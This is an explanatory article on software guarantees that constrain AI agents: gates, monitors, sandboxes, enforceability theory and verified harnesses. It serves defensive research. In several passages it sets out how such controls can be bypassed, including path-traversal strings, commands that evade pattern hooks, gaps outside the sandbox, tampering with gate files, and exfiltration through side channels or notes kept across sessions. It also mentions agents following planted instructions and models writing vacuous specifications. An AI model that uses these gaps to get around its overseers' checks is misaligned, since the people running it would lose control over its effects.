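# Software-level guarantees for AI agent actions with real-world effects

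## How a model's output becomes an effect in the world

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can change files, send emails, or move money between accounts. Ordinary software sits between the model and those effects, and it can carry out the model's requests or refuse them. A software-level guarantee is a claim about what that software will allow, such as "the agent never writes outside this folder" or "the agent never pays one recipient more than 500 dollars in a day". These guarantees limit what the model's output can do without changing the model, whereas most other work on AI safety tries to change or inspect the model itself.

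The idea comes from older engineering. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares it with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, and with relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. A relief valve responds to a single quantity, pressure, which is also what bursts the boiler. But an agent with a command line can do most of what a programmer can, and a rule about its commands may be only loosely connected to the harm people want to prevent.

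### One request, from text to disk

Suppose a developer types "clean up the test folder" to a coding agent. The model receives this sentence and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. It returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the call might name a command-line tool and give the argument `rm -rf test`. On a Unix system, this command would delete the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, but it has not run yet.

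The harness, the program that runs the model, takes the argument out of the tool call and passes it to a shell. The shell starts the `rm` program, which calls the operating system to remove the files one by one. The operating system checks whether the process has permission, which it does because the agent runs under the developer's account. The file system marks the space as free. The harness then sends the command's output back to the model (a successful `rm` prints nothing), and the model either makes another tool call or writes its final answer.

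Suppose a colleague had the only copy of three days of hand-labelled test data in that folder. The harm is the loss of that work, and nothing in the chain from model to disk records it. The same deletion in a folder of scratch output would have harmed nobody.

Anthropic's servers run some tools themselves, such as web search and hosted code execution. They usually do so before the developer's application has received any response, and the application then receives a record of what already ran. A check inside the developer's harness therefore comes too late to block these calls.

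### Gate, monitor and sandbox

A gate is software that runs between the tool call and its execution, and allows, blocks or rewrites an action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses essentially this definition and stresses that the gate has to decide before an irreversible action commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a script (a "hook") that runs before a tool call and can deny it. Anthropic gives an example close to the present case, a hook that searches the command for `rm -rf` and so stops `rm -rf /tmp/build`.

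Anthropic also lists a Claude Code hook that fires after a tool call succeeds. Software that runs at that point is a monitor, which observes and reports. In the test folder example, its report would arrive after the data was gone. A monitor can act as a gate only where it can still stop the action, as with a payment queued until the evening.

A gate in the harness can use only the command's text and whatever history the harness keeps, which is often too little to determine what the command will do. For example, `make clean` may delete the same folder as an `rm` command without containing the letters `rm`. Anthropic notes a similar limitation in one of Claude Code's pattern lists, where an entry for `docker` doesn't match a script that calls docker internally or a command that uses docker's full path.

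A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. The limits also cover everything that process starts, so they apply equally to `make clean` and `rm -rf`. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any keys it reads, and one with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

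None of this protects the colleague's data, because by default a sandboxed command in Claude Code may write anywhere in the working directory, which includes the test folder. The sandbox may also make the loss more likely. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt because the sandbox limits what they can affect. It still applies the usual permission check to `rm` on paths it recognises as critical, but a project's test folder would probably not count as one. The developer, who might have remembered whose data was in the folder, would then not be asked to approve the deletion.

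The boundary also has gaps. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when a user turns it on, it applies only to shell commands. The built-in file-editing tools, hooks, and the local servers that supply extra tools all run outside it. A guarantee about files therefore requires that every effect the agent can cause passes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation, which a harness does not meet by default.

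### From a rule about deletions to a claim about lost work

The gate has the command and the sandbox has the path, but neither has information about whether people still need the files. Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, worked on this problem long before language models. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a framework for it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recounts that they later condensed the framework with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000).

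In that framework a requirement is a statement about the world that people want to be true. A specification is a statement about events at the software's boundary, and the software can make it true by itself. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that links the two. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that follows the 1997 paper, has a handy test for it: a domain assumption describes the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

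E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. If the deduction needs another fact, that fact belongs in E.

Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers care about the position of the car, which the control software cannot control directly. It relies on the motor and on sensors in the shaft. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the machinery lets the car travel 14 inches instead, the same software will leave passengers with a step of nearly six inches. Jackson attributes such failures to errors in the requirements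 work, since the program did what its specification demanded.

Let T be the set of files in the test folder and L the set of files that hold live work, meaning work that somebody still needs and cannot reproduce.

- S: the agent deletes a file only if the file is in T.
- E: no file is in both T and L.
- R: no action of the agent destroys a file in L.

Does R follow? Suppose an action of the agent destroyed some file f in L. Then the agent deleted f, so by S the file was in T, so by E it was not in L, which is a contradiction. But the step "then the agent deleted f" appears in neither S nor E. A program can also destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. One repair is to assume that the agent has no means of overwriting files, which is false for any agent with a shell. The better one is to strengthen S: the agent deletes *or changes* a file only if the file is in T. (The phrase "in T"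 needs care as well, because a folder can contain links to other folders.)

Although the argument is now valid, the colleague's data is still gone. The gate worked correctly throughout, but E became false on the day she saved her first file there.

According to Jackson's account of specifications, the gate cannot enforce R directly with a rule such as "never delete live work". Software can forbid an event only under a condition that it can evaluate from the history of events it shares with the world, and that history does not show whether somebody still needs the work. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. A conventional lift cannot tell passengers apart, so no program can do this without a change to the lift itself.

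The developer's team could similarly agree to keep everything they need in version control, the system that stores past versions of a project's files, and have the gate block the deletion of any file with changes not yet stored there. Software could then check whether a file can be deleted safely, which otherwise only the team would know. This adds the assumption that the stored versions survive. Git, the most common such system, normally keeps them in a hidden folder inside the project, where an agent with a shell can delete them too.

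Some assumptions depend on how people behave. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* calls these "expectations", as opposed to hypotheses about physical conditions, and says they may call for documented procedures that people follow. "Nobody keeps live work in the test folder" is an expectation, and a fragile one if nobody has told colleagues about it. His running example is a car whose software releases the handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move off. He also notes that the motor speeds up when the air conditioner starts. Starting the air conditioner in a parked car would therefore release the brake. He adds that assumptions tend to change as the world does, which is one reason to write them down in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

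### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The claim "the agent changes nothing outside the test folder" can mean different things depending on what supports it. Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees as empirical, distributional or universal.

An empirical claim is about what happened in tests, for example that the agent changed nothing outside the folder in 200 trial runs. Applying it to any other run is extrapolation.

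A distributional claim attaches a probability to a stated population of cases. Suppose the team asks a second model to judge whether a folder holds live work, and tests it on 300 randomly chosen folders that do. If the model catches all 300, the standard one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound puts its miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to folders from the same population, so it does not cover a folder in which someone has planted a note that reads "all files here are disposable".

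A universal claim covers every output the model could produce, given stated assumptions about the software. Moon and Varshney prove one for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model as a procedure with no body. The checker assumes nothing about what the procedure returns beyond its type, so it accepts the proof only if the rules hold for every action of that type. The rules require the agent to read files only under a configured folder, call only tools on an approved list, and stop after a set number of steps. The interface has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that whether the method extends to a full-size harness is an open question.

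They also place training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback at the distributional level, at least when the methods' assumptions hold. That seems generous, because such training does not normally come with a failure rate for a stated population, and without one the evidence is a set of test results.

Not every rule can be guaranteed to hold in all cases. Ray describes an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient exactly, because checking the cap takes only arithmetic. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is different because a person or program has to decide what counts as personal data, and will sometimes be wrong. Ray therefore uses "certified" to mean either exact enforcement, taking such decisions as given, or a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions. Ray states explicitly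 that the term does not mean universal semantic safety. Formal limits on gates narrow the choice of rules further.

A universal claim, where one is available, is appealing because it requires no proof about the model, which nobody can currently give. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which hidden behaviours, deliberately planted in a model, survived standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. A rule that holds for every output holds despite these problems. It applies whether the agent misunderstood which folder the developer meant or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. The team can also replace the model with a newer one and keep the proof.

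Moon and Varshney say that the condition behind their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the proof but less convincing for a deployed system, because the proof assumes that every effect passes through the checked interface, and an operating system bug can break that assumption. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and let a process gain privileges it should not have. A more capable agent is more likely to find similar flaws. They advise putting a sandbox underneath the verified layer and keeping the interface narrow, because including a general-purpose shell reduces the guarantee to whatever holds for the shell.

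Dafny would reject a faulty proof, but it has no way to detect an effect that bypasses the interface, or a policy that fails to capture what people meant. Nor does any proof about the gate bear on the contents of the test folder. Since R follows from S and E together, R can fail only when at least one of them does:

P(R fails) ≤ P(S fails) + P(E fails)

A proof reduces the first term on the right to zero if its own assumptions hold. If one project in twenty has live work in its test folder, the second term is 5 per cent. It stays at that level until someone changes how people use the folder or gives the gate a way to check for live work.

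## Stating a claim that a gate can enforce

Many sensible rules cannot be enforced by any gate, and if S is one of them, nobody can prove that a gate enforces it. "No recipient gets more than 500 dollars in a day" is easy to enforce because a violation becomes certain at the payment that exceeds the limit. A gate that has to allow or refuse each payment on the spot cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually confirmed", because an unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later, so there is no moment at which a violation becomes certain.

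### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of the agent. Suppose an assistant works under a cap of 500 dollars per recipient per day and asks for four transfers on one day:

1. 200 dollars to Ana
2. 50 dollars to Ben
3. 200 dollars to Ana
4. 200 dollars to Ana

After the third transfer, Ana has received 400 dollars, which the cap permits. The fourth would bring her total to 600, which exceeds the cap. The four transfers together are a bad prefix, meaning a finite sequence of actions that breaks the rule no matter how the run continues. Any other finite sequence is a good prefix.

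Let P be the set of traces that a rule permits. A finite trace u is a bad prefix if neither u nor any continuation of u is in P. P is a safety property if every trace outside P starts with a bad prefix. This technical use of "safety" has little to do with harm. For example, "Every transfer must exceed 10,000 dollars" is a safety property, since a single transfer of 10,000 dollars or less breaks it permanently.

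The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefixes. A run that ends with an unconfirmed payment breaks the rule, but until the run ends, a confirmation could still arrive. Computer scientists call such a rule a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that only safety properties can be enforced by a mechanism that follows a program step by step and terminates it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

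His argument starts from the information available to the monitor. The monitor has a record of only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs. The monitor also has no information about the future, and the program might halt at any moment. It therefore cannot let a run continue if the partial run would be unacceptable as it stands, even if a later step might correct the problem. Finally, the monitor must reject a run after finitely many steps if it rejects it at all. Any rule that fits these conditions is a safety property.

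One of Schneider's examples is a seller who takes payment for a service. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing has taken no forbidden step. Similarly, a monitor cannot make an agent complete a customer's order if the agent ends its run with the order half finished.

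A monitor that halted every program immediately would prevent every violation, so a useful definition of "enforce" must require more than preventing violations. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires both soundness and transparency. A sound monitor allows only runs that satisfy the rule. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already satisfies the rule. Under the strictest reading of transparency, which
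 leaves such runs unchanged, the paper proves that stop-only monitors can enforce exactly those safety properties for which a computer can decide whether a finite run complies, except the rule that forbids everything, including doing nothing.

### Holding actions back

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. Ligatti and his colleagues model them as edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. The monitor queues the action and replies to the program as if the request had gone through. If the queued sequence turns out to be acceptable, the monitor releases it. Databases handle transactions similarly.

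An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment in a queue until its confirmation arrives. If none arrives, the automaton never releases the payment. This method can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, but only those under which an acceptable run keeps returning to a point where everything so far is settled. It fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and a new payment always starts before the previous one is confirmed, because the queue then never reaches a settled point. To release the first confirmation in its original order, the automaton would also have to release the second payment, which is still unconfirmed. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example with resources that a program opens and closes.

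Holding an action back also requires that nobody outside the system needs it yet. Ligatti and his colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. A payment that the recipient has to confirm is similar, because the money must arrive before the recipient can confirm it, and the monitor cannot then take it back.

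Ray turns this into a short proof that no gate enforces the confirmation rule. If the gate blocks the agent's first payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment, the rule fails when no confirmation follows. Ray attributes this result to irreversibility, but it also depends on the gate being unable to wait, because Ray's gate must allow, block or replace each action at once. Even an irreversible payment can wait in a queue if the person who confirms it is a manager who can do so before the money arrives.

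In that case the team can reverse the rule so that no payment leaves before a manager has confirmed it. This is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce. If the recipient has to confirm, the team could forbid a new payment to anyone who has not confirmed the last one. Each recipient could then have at most one unconfirmed payment, which is weaker than the original rule but may be enough.

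### Exactly the rules whose good prefixes a gate can recognise

Ray's July 2026 preprint adapts these results to agents. The gate blocks individual actions and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ended the program. Actions carry data such as names and amounts, so infinitely many are possible. A rule may also refer to predicates such as "contains personal data", and the main theorem assumes an oracle that evaluates these predicates exactly.

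Given those answers, a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule permits at least one trace, is a safety property, and has good prefixes that the gate's program can recognise. The program recognises them if it can determine whether any finite sequence of actions is a good prefix. How much a gate can recognise depends on its memory. Ray's gates have a fixed set of internal states, a few slots for stored values, and counters for each recipient or other key. The theorem still holds if the gate may be any program, with "recognise" meaning "decide by some computation".

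Suppose first that a program recognises the good prefixes. The gate keeps a history of the actions it has let through. When the agent proposes another action, the gate runs the program on the history plus this action, and blocks the action if the extended history is not a good prefix. The history therefore never contains a bad prefix, and since every violation of a safety property begins with one, no violation occurs. Every prefix of a run that complies with the rule is good, so the gate never interferes with such a run.

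Now suppose that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of x could still continue into a compliant trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, the gate can never tell whether it is seeing x or a compliant trace that begins the same way. Transparency therefore requires it to allow each action. The gate ends up allowing all of x, which breaks the rule, so it is not sound, contrary to the assumption.

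The theorem also requires that the good prefixes be recognisable. Running a finite sequence through the gate tests this, because the sequence is a good prefix exactly when the gate leaves it unchanged.

Ray's proof has a slip in the argument about x. Ray defines soundness as the absence of bad prefixes and then derives the contradiction from a bad prefix of x, but x has none by construction. The argument works with the definition used by Ligatti and his colleagues, in which soundness means that whatever the gate lets through satisfies the rule. The slip matters little because the limit to safety properties is an old and well-established result, but the newer parts of this recent preprint deserve more caution.

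Letting the gate rewrite actions or decide partly at random does not extend the set of rules it can enforce. Soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals, so if an agent responds to a block by trying different arguments, the gate applies the same check each time. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent wasting hours on retries.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

A rule that can never fire is worse than no rule, because people will rely on it. A mistyped tool name or a condition that contradicts another can cause this. Ideally, a program would check a set of rules and warn about any that no sequence of actions could violate.

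Ray shows that no such program can exist for every rule in a rich enough language. A language is rich enough if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero. A simple computer called the two-counter machine has only these operations, yet with suitable encoding it can carry out any computation. Any program for this machine can be turned into a rule that executes one instruction each time the agent performs an action called "tick" and forbids the tick at which the program halts. A procedure that could tell whether any such rule ever fires could therefore tell whether any program ever halts, and no general procedure can do that.

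The gate can still enforce this rule easily, because it only has to execute one instruction per action. Checking the rule beforehand is harder. A search through longer and longer sequences will eventually find a violation if one exists, but finding nothing after a week doesn't prove that there is none. Gates written as ordinary scripts, such as Claude Code's hooks, have the same problem, since a script can contain any computation.

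Ray's fragment, a more restricted language, avoids this problem. Its counters only go up, and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. One recipient's counters do not affect another's. For such rules, a program can always determine whether a violation is possible. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the rule, though the program may take a very long time.

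The method relies on two simplifications. First, the total never decreases, so with a cap of 500 dollars the checker can treat every total above 500 as 501. If amounts are whole dollars, that leaves only 502 values to consider. Second, recipients do not affect each other, so if the cap can be broken for any recipient, it can also be broken in a run with only one. The checker therefore needs to examine only single-recipient runs.

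Ray shows that the fragment covers spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after access is revoked". It doesn't cover a limit on payments minus refunds, because a refund would lower the counter. Ray supplements the proof with a script that compares the simplified and full versions of the rules for caps up to three and traces of up to five actions, and describes it as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

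### Events that a gate observes but cannot stop

Gates cannot enforce all safety properties. Schneider noted one exception, the rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This rule has bad prefixes, but the passing of time completes each of them, and no monitor can prevent that.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, first published in 2012, build this exception into the theory. They divide events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. Two rules illustrate the difference:

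- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver on every request within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and refusing logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because the fourth tick without a delivery breaks the rule and there is no forbidden action to stop before then. The revised condition for enforcement is that every violation must be completed by an event the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues show that, for rules a finite-state machine can express, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the enforcement mechanism.

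An agent's gate can at best observe the actions of other people, too. Suppose a bookkeeper pays Ana 300 dollars through the bank's website. The gate cannot stop this payment, so it cannot guarantee that Ana receives at most 500 dollars a day from the company. It can guarantee only that the agent makes no transfer that would take her recorded total for the day above 500 dollars. For that it needs a prompt and accurate report of the bookkeeper's payment.

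### Why one trace cannot settle a question of secrecy

Suppose an assistant reads a file of salaries and then emails an outsider, "Let's meet at three." The message may be innocent, but if the assistant would have written "four" had the director's salary been higher, it reveals information about the salary to anyone who knows the code. The trace is the same in both cases, which differ only in what the assistant would have done in another run with other figures in the file.

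Schneider uses this point to show that a ban on information flow is not a safety property. The ban concerns how the values in one possible run relate to those in others, so it is not even a rule about single runs. Researchers now call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties. Ligatti and his colleagues mention another such rule, that the cryptographic keys a program generates should be evenly spread over all possible keys, which no single key can break.

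Blocking actions can even create a leak. It cannot create a violation of a safety property, because removing some of the possible runs doesn't change whether the remaining ones satisfy the property. But suppose the assistant picks the meeting time at random, without regard to the salaries, and a gate blocks "three" whenever the director's salary is high. An email that proposes three o'clock now reveals that the salary is low, which it would not have done without the gate.

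The usual solution is to replace a requirement about all possible runs with a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The gate needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a read has occurred. Since every message is sent before the agent reads the file, no message can depend on what the file contains. Because the rule is stricter, it also blocks many harmless messages.

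It also depends on what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule must cover them all. For an agent, these might include a calendar invitation, a comment on a shared document, or a web address with the data written into it. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the gate must also keep its one bit between sessions. Otherwise the agent could read the file on Monday and email the contents from its notes on Tuesday.

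### Three rules for one assistant

Ray's email and payments assistant has a third rule besides the daily cap and the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. It may send nothing after the user revokes its access.

For the cap, the gate keeps one total for each pair of recipient and day. It adds the proposed amount to the total and blocks the transfer if the sum is over the limit. With Ana's total at 400 dollars and a cap of 500, it blocks another 200 and leaves the total at 400, so a later transfer of 100 still goes through. Each new day starts a new total, so the gate never has to reset anything, but it needs a clock that the agent cannot alter. It must also refuse negative amounts, because a transfer of minus 200 dollars would lower the total and make room for more.

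Now suppose Ana holds two accounts and the gate identifies recipients by account number. The assistant can send each account two transfers of 200 dollars, so Ana receives 800. The gate correctly applies its rule, since neither account's total exceeds 500. But the rule S is about accounts and the requirement R is about people, so enforcing S guarantees R only under the assumption that each person has one account, which is false here.

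The team could ask the bank for a verified customer number and keep the totals by customer instead. The guarantee would then depend on the bank's records, and it would still not cover money sent to Ana's husband. The limit also resets at midnight, so even with a single account, Ana could receive 400 dollars at 11.59 p.m. and another 400 two minutes later. If the harm is the loss of more than 500 dollars before anyone notices, a limit per calendar day does not prevent it.

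The revocation rule needs a single bit, which the gate sets when the user revokes access. The gate cannot control when the user does this, but it can enforce the rule by refusing any later send. However, an email that the gate approved one second before the revocation may leave the mail server one second after it. This will look like a violation to the user, although the gate recorded the events in the permitted order. The team can either move the check to the mail server or state the claim in terms of approval by the gate.

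The cap and the revocation rule can have separate gates, written by different people. Schneider observes that monitors used together enforce all their rules, and here an action has to pass both checks.

The rule on personal data has the right form because a single email with personal data to a stranger completes a bad prefix, and the gate can refuse to send that email. Ray's theorem would apply if an oracle could say exactly which emails contain personal data. If a fallible judge replaces the oracle, the claim is about how often the judge is wrong, which Ray treats separately with statistical methods. Even a perfect judge of single emails would miss a phone number that the assistant splits across two emails.

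A stricter rule that forbids all email to anyone not on the list needs no judge. This might be acceptable for an assistant that writes mainly to colleagues, but it would block most of the work of one that answers enquiries from the public.

### Questions to ask of a proposed claim

Someone who has to build or assess a guarantee can put these questions to it in order:

1. Could a complete record of one run show that the claim is false? If the answer depends on what the agent would have done in other runs, the claim is out of reach, and the team needs a stricter rule about single runs.
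2. Does every violation become certain at some finite point? If things could always still turn out well, the claim is out of reach until it has a deadline or a different form.
3. Can the gate prevent the event that completes the violation? If that event is the passing of time or somebody else's action, software can report the violation but cannot stop it.
4. Can the gate compute, from the information it has at that moment, whether the action completes a violation? If so, the claim is enforceable. If a fallible judge has to supply part of the answer, the team can only estimate how often the claim will fail.
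5. Do the terms of the rule match the things people care about? A mismatch, like the one between accounts and people, does not make the rule harder to enforce. It means that enforcing the rule may not prevent the harm.

The claim "the agent never leaves a customer's complaint unanswered" fails the second question because an answer could always come tomorrow. "The agent answers every complaint within 24 hours" passes the second question but fails the third, because the violation happens when time runs out, and a gate can't stop time from passing. The team could settle for "the agent starts no other task while a complaint has been open for more than 20 hours". A gate can enforce this by refusing to start the other task, although the agent might then do nothing and leave the complaint unanswered.

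How complaints arrive determines whether the gate can do this exactly. If customers choose "complaint" from a menu, the gate can read the label, and the remaining risk is that a customer with a complaint picks "general question". If complaints come as ordinary emails, a model or a person has to recognise them, and the team has to measure how many complaints the model or person misses.

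## Making every effect pass through the gate

The 500-dollar cap on payments to Ana fails if the agent can pay her without going through the gate. Suppose the agent can run short programs and read a settings file that contains the bank password. It can then log in to the bank and send the money itself, while the gate's total for Ana stays at zero. A proof about the gate's rules doesn't cover this payment. To guarantee the cap, we also have to show complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the gate.

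### Three conditions from 1972

The US Air Force faced a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed an attacker who already had a valid account and could write programs. An agent with a shell has much the same powers, whether it misunderstands its task or follows instructions planted in a web page.

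Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates the size requirement with the monitor being provable.

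Commercial systems of the time failed all three. On one Honeywell machine, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify completely, and several test teams had broken into it.

In an agent's harness, "always invoked" means that all code acting for the agent calls the gate first. Anderson allows exceptions, but any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small. The file-editing tools that run outside Claude Code's sandbox, for example, need the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

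*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that blocking prevents violations under certain conditions, two of which are easy to forget. The gate must block when it crashes or times out, and it must check each action against the effects completed so far. Suppose Ana has received 200 dollars and the agent requests two more transfers of 200 at the same moment. If both checks read the total before either transfer updates it, both calculate a new total of 400 and pass, and Ana receives 600 dollars that day. To prevent this, the harness has to treat the check and the payment as one indivisible step.

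A gate is tamper-proof if the agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or its records. A gate script in the project folder is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit that folder. The running totals, the clock and the list of approved recipients need the same protection as the code.

A guarantee usually depends on more than the gate, and all of it should be small enough for someone to check. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation system whose core runs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The core checks each tool call and deducts it from a quota before the tool runs. But the guarantee also depends on the Python code that carries calls to the core, people's declarations about where data came from, and the behaviour of the outside tools. The core can confirm that a reviewer's approval exists, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right.

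### Proving a harness safe for every action

Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, requires a typed interface, meaning a fixed list of the kinds of action the model can request and the arguments each one takes. The proof assumes the model can return any action of these types, in any order.

The next step is to define a simplified harness, the abstract machine M. When M receives an action a in state s, it produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. The event is either an effect on the outside world or, if M refuses the action, a record that nothing happened. A policy Π_M(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step complies with the rules. For file reading, the policy requires that any file M reads is under a configured folder.

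Dafny then checks that every step M can take satisfies Π_M. The proof for reading needs only two cases, even though there are infinitely many possible file paths, because M compares the path with the folder and then either reads the file or does nothing. Both outcomes satisfy Π_M.

The actual harness is more complicated than M. Moon and Varshney model its main loop as a second machine, H, with its own policy Π_H, and define which states and events of H correspond to those of M. Dafny checks three facts about this correspondence:

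- The starting states correspond.
- From corresponding states, every step of H has a matching step of M with the same action and a corresponding event, and the new states correspond too.
- If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the matching step of H satisfies Π_H.

A machine H that meets these conditions refines M. The theorem is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every run of H that they can produce,

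Π_H(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true for all i ≥ 0.

Every run of H has a matching complete run of M with the same actions, because the starting states correspond and, by the second fact, each step of H has a matching step of M. Every step of that run of M satisfies Π_M, because M complies for all sequences of actions. By the third fact, every step of H therefore satisfies Π_H.

Finally, Dafny compiles an executable version of the loop into Python. A team has to run this compiled loop to benefit from the proof.

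### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about events in a model. To extend it to real-world effects, Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears as an event of H. Under this assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, every outside effect satisfies Π_H. The guarantee therefore assumes Anderson's "always invoked" property, which someone has to establish separately for each deployment.

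After Dafny has done its work, the trusted base still contains:

- the policy Π_H
- the definitions of which states and events correspond
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's text into typed actions and passes them to the loop
- Dafny's verifier and compiler

The theorem doesn't cover the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, and a deployment relies on those too.

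The policy needs particular attention because Dafny takes it as given. In the PocketFlow proof, the policy for reading files requires the path string to start with the name of the configured folder. The string `/work/project/../../etc/passwd` starts with `/work/project`, but on a Unix system it leads to `/etc/passwd`. Unless other code resolves the `..` segments first, the read complies with the policy but reaches a file outside the folder. Rules in the operating system's kernel are better suited to this check because they apply to the file actually opened.

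A policy can also be true because it never applies. Moon and Varshney tested a method in which Claude models write the specifications and proofs, using an agent that reads documents from an approved list. Their template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the models could read the agent's code, they left the tool-call field empty throughout. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. The specification passed all three of the method's quality checks. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies in at least one reachable state.

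### How a shell empties the interface

PocketFlow's policy restricts the agent to approved tools. Suppose a team adds an approved tool called `run_command`, which passes any text to a shell. The proof still holds, but the guarantee now rules out very little, because deleting a folder, uploading a customer file and starting a background program all count as calls to an approved tool.

A policy that checks only the text of a command would not help much. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example with three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. The second overwrites the report with a confidential inventory. The third has exactly the same text as the first, but it leaks the inventory.

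Removing the shell doesn't always stop an agent from running arbitrary programs. A coding agent has to run tests, and if it also writes them, it can put any program into them. This makes even a narrow-sounding tool like `run_tests` as general as a shell. Anderson similarly argued that a secure database query system was feasible on existing machines only if its users couldn't use it for general programming. When reviewing a tool, it's worth checking whether the agent can influence anything the tool runs as code.

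### Checking effects below the harness

If the agent has to run code, a check can sit lower in the system, at a point the code cannot bypass. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine and the monitor outside it, on the host. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. The monitor can hold file changes in a temporary layer and network requests at a proxy until it releases or refuses them.

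Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They assume that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker. They need the last assumption because they treat the agent's connection to its model as internal. Given these assumptions, the guarantees follow almost by definition, so the most important evidence is evidence that the virtual machine has no other exits.

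An effect can go through the monitor and still be harmful. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. Attack success fell from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, with a language model deciding the cases that the written rules left open. The attacks that still succeeded do not contradict the three guarantees, which cover whether an effect goes through the monitor, not whether the monitor decides correctly. A stricter version refused everything the rules did not clearly permit. It had about the same attack success but completed only 42.7 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1 per cent for the normal version.

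Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, places its check inside the operating system. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), and then keeps or discards the changes. These records do not show what a program does with data internally, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. Because of this caution, Tether blocked 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs on two benchmarks of coding agents.

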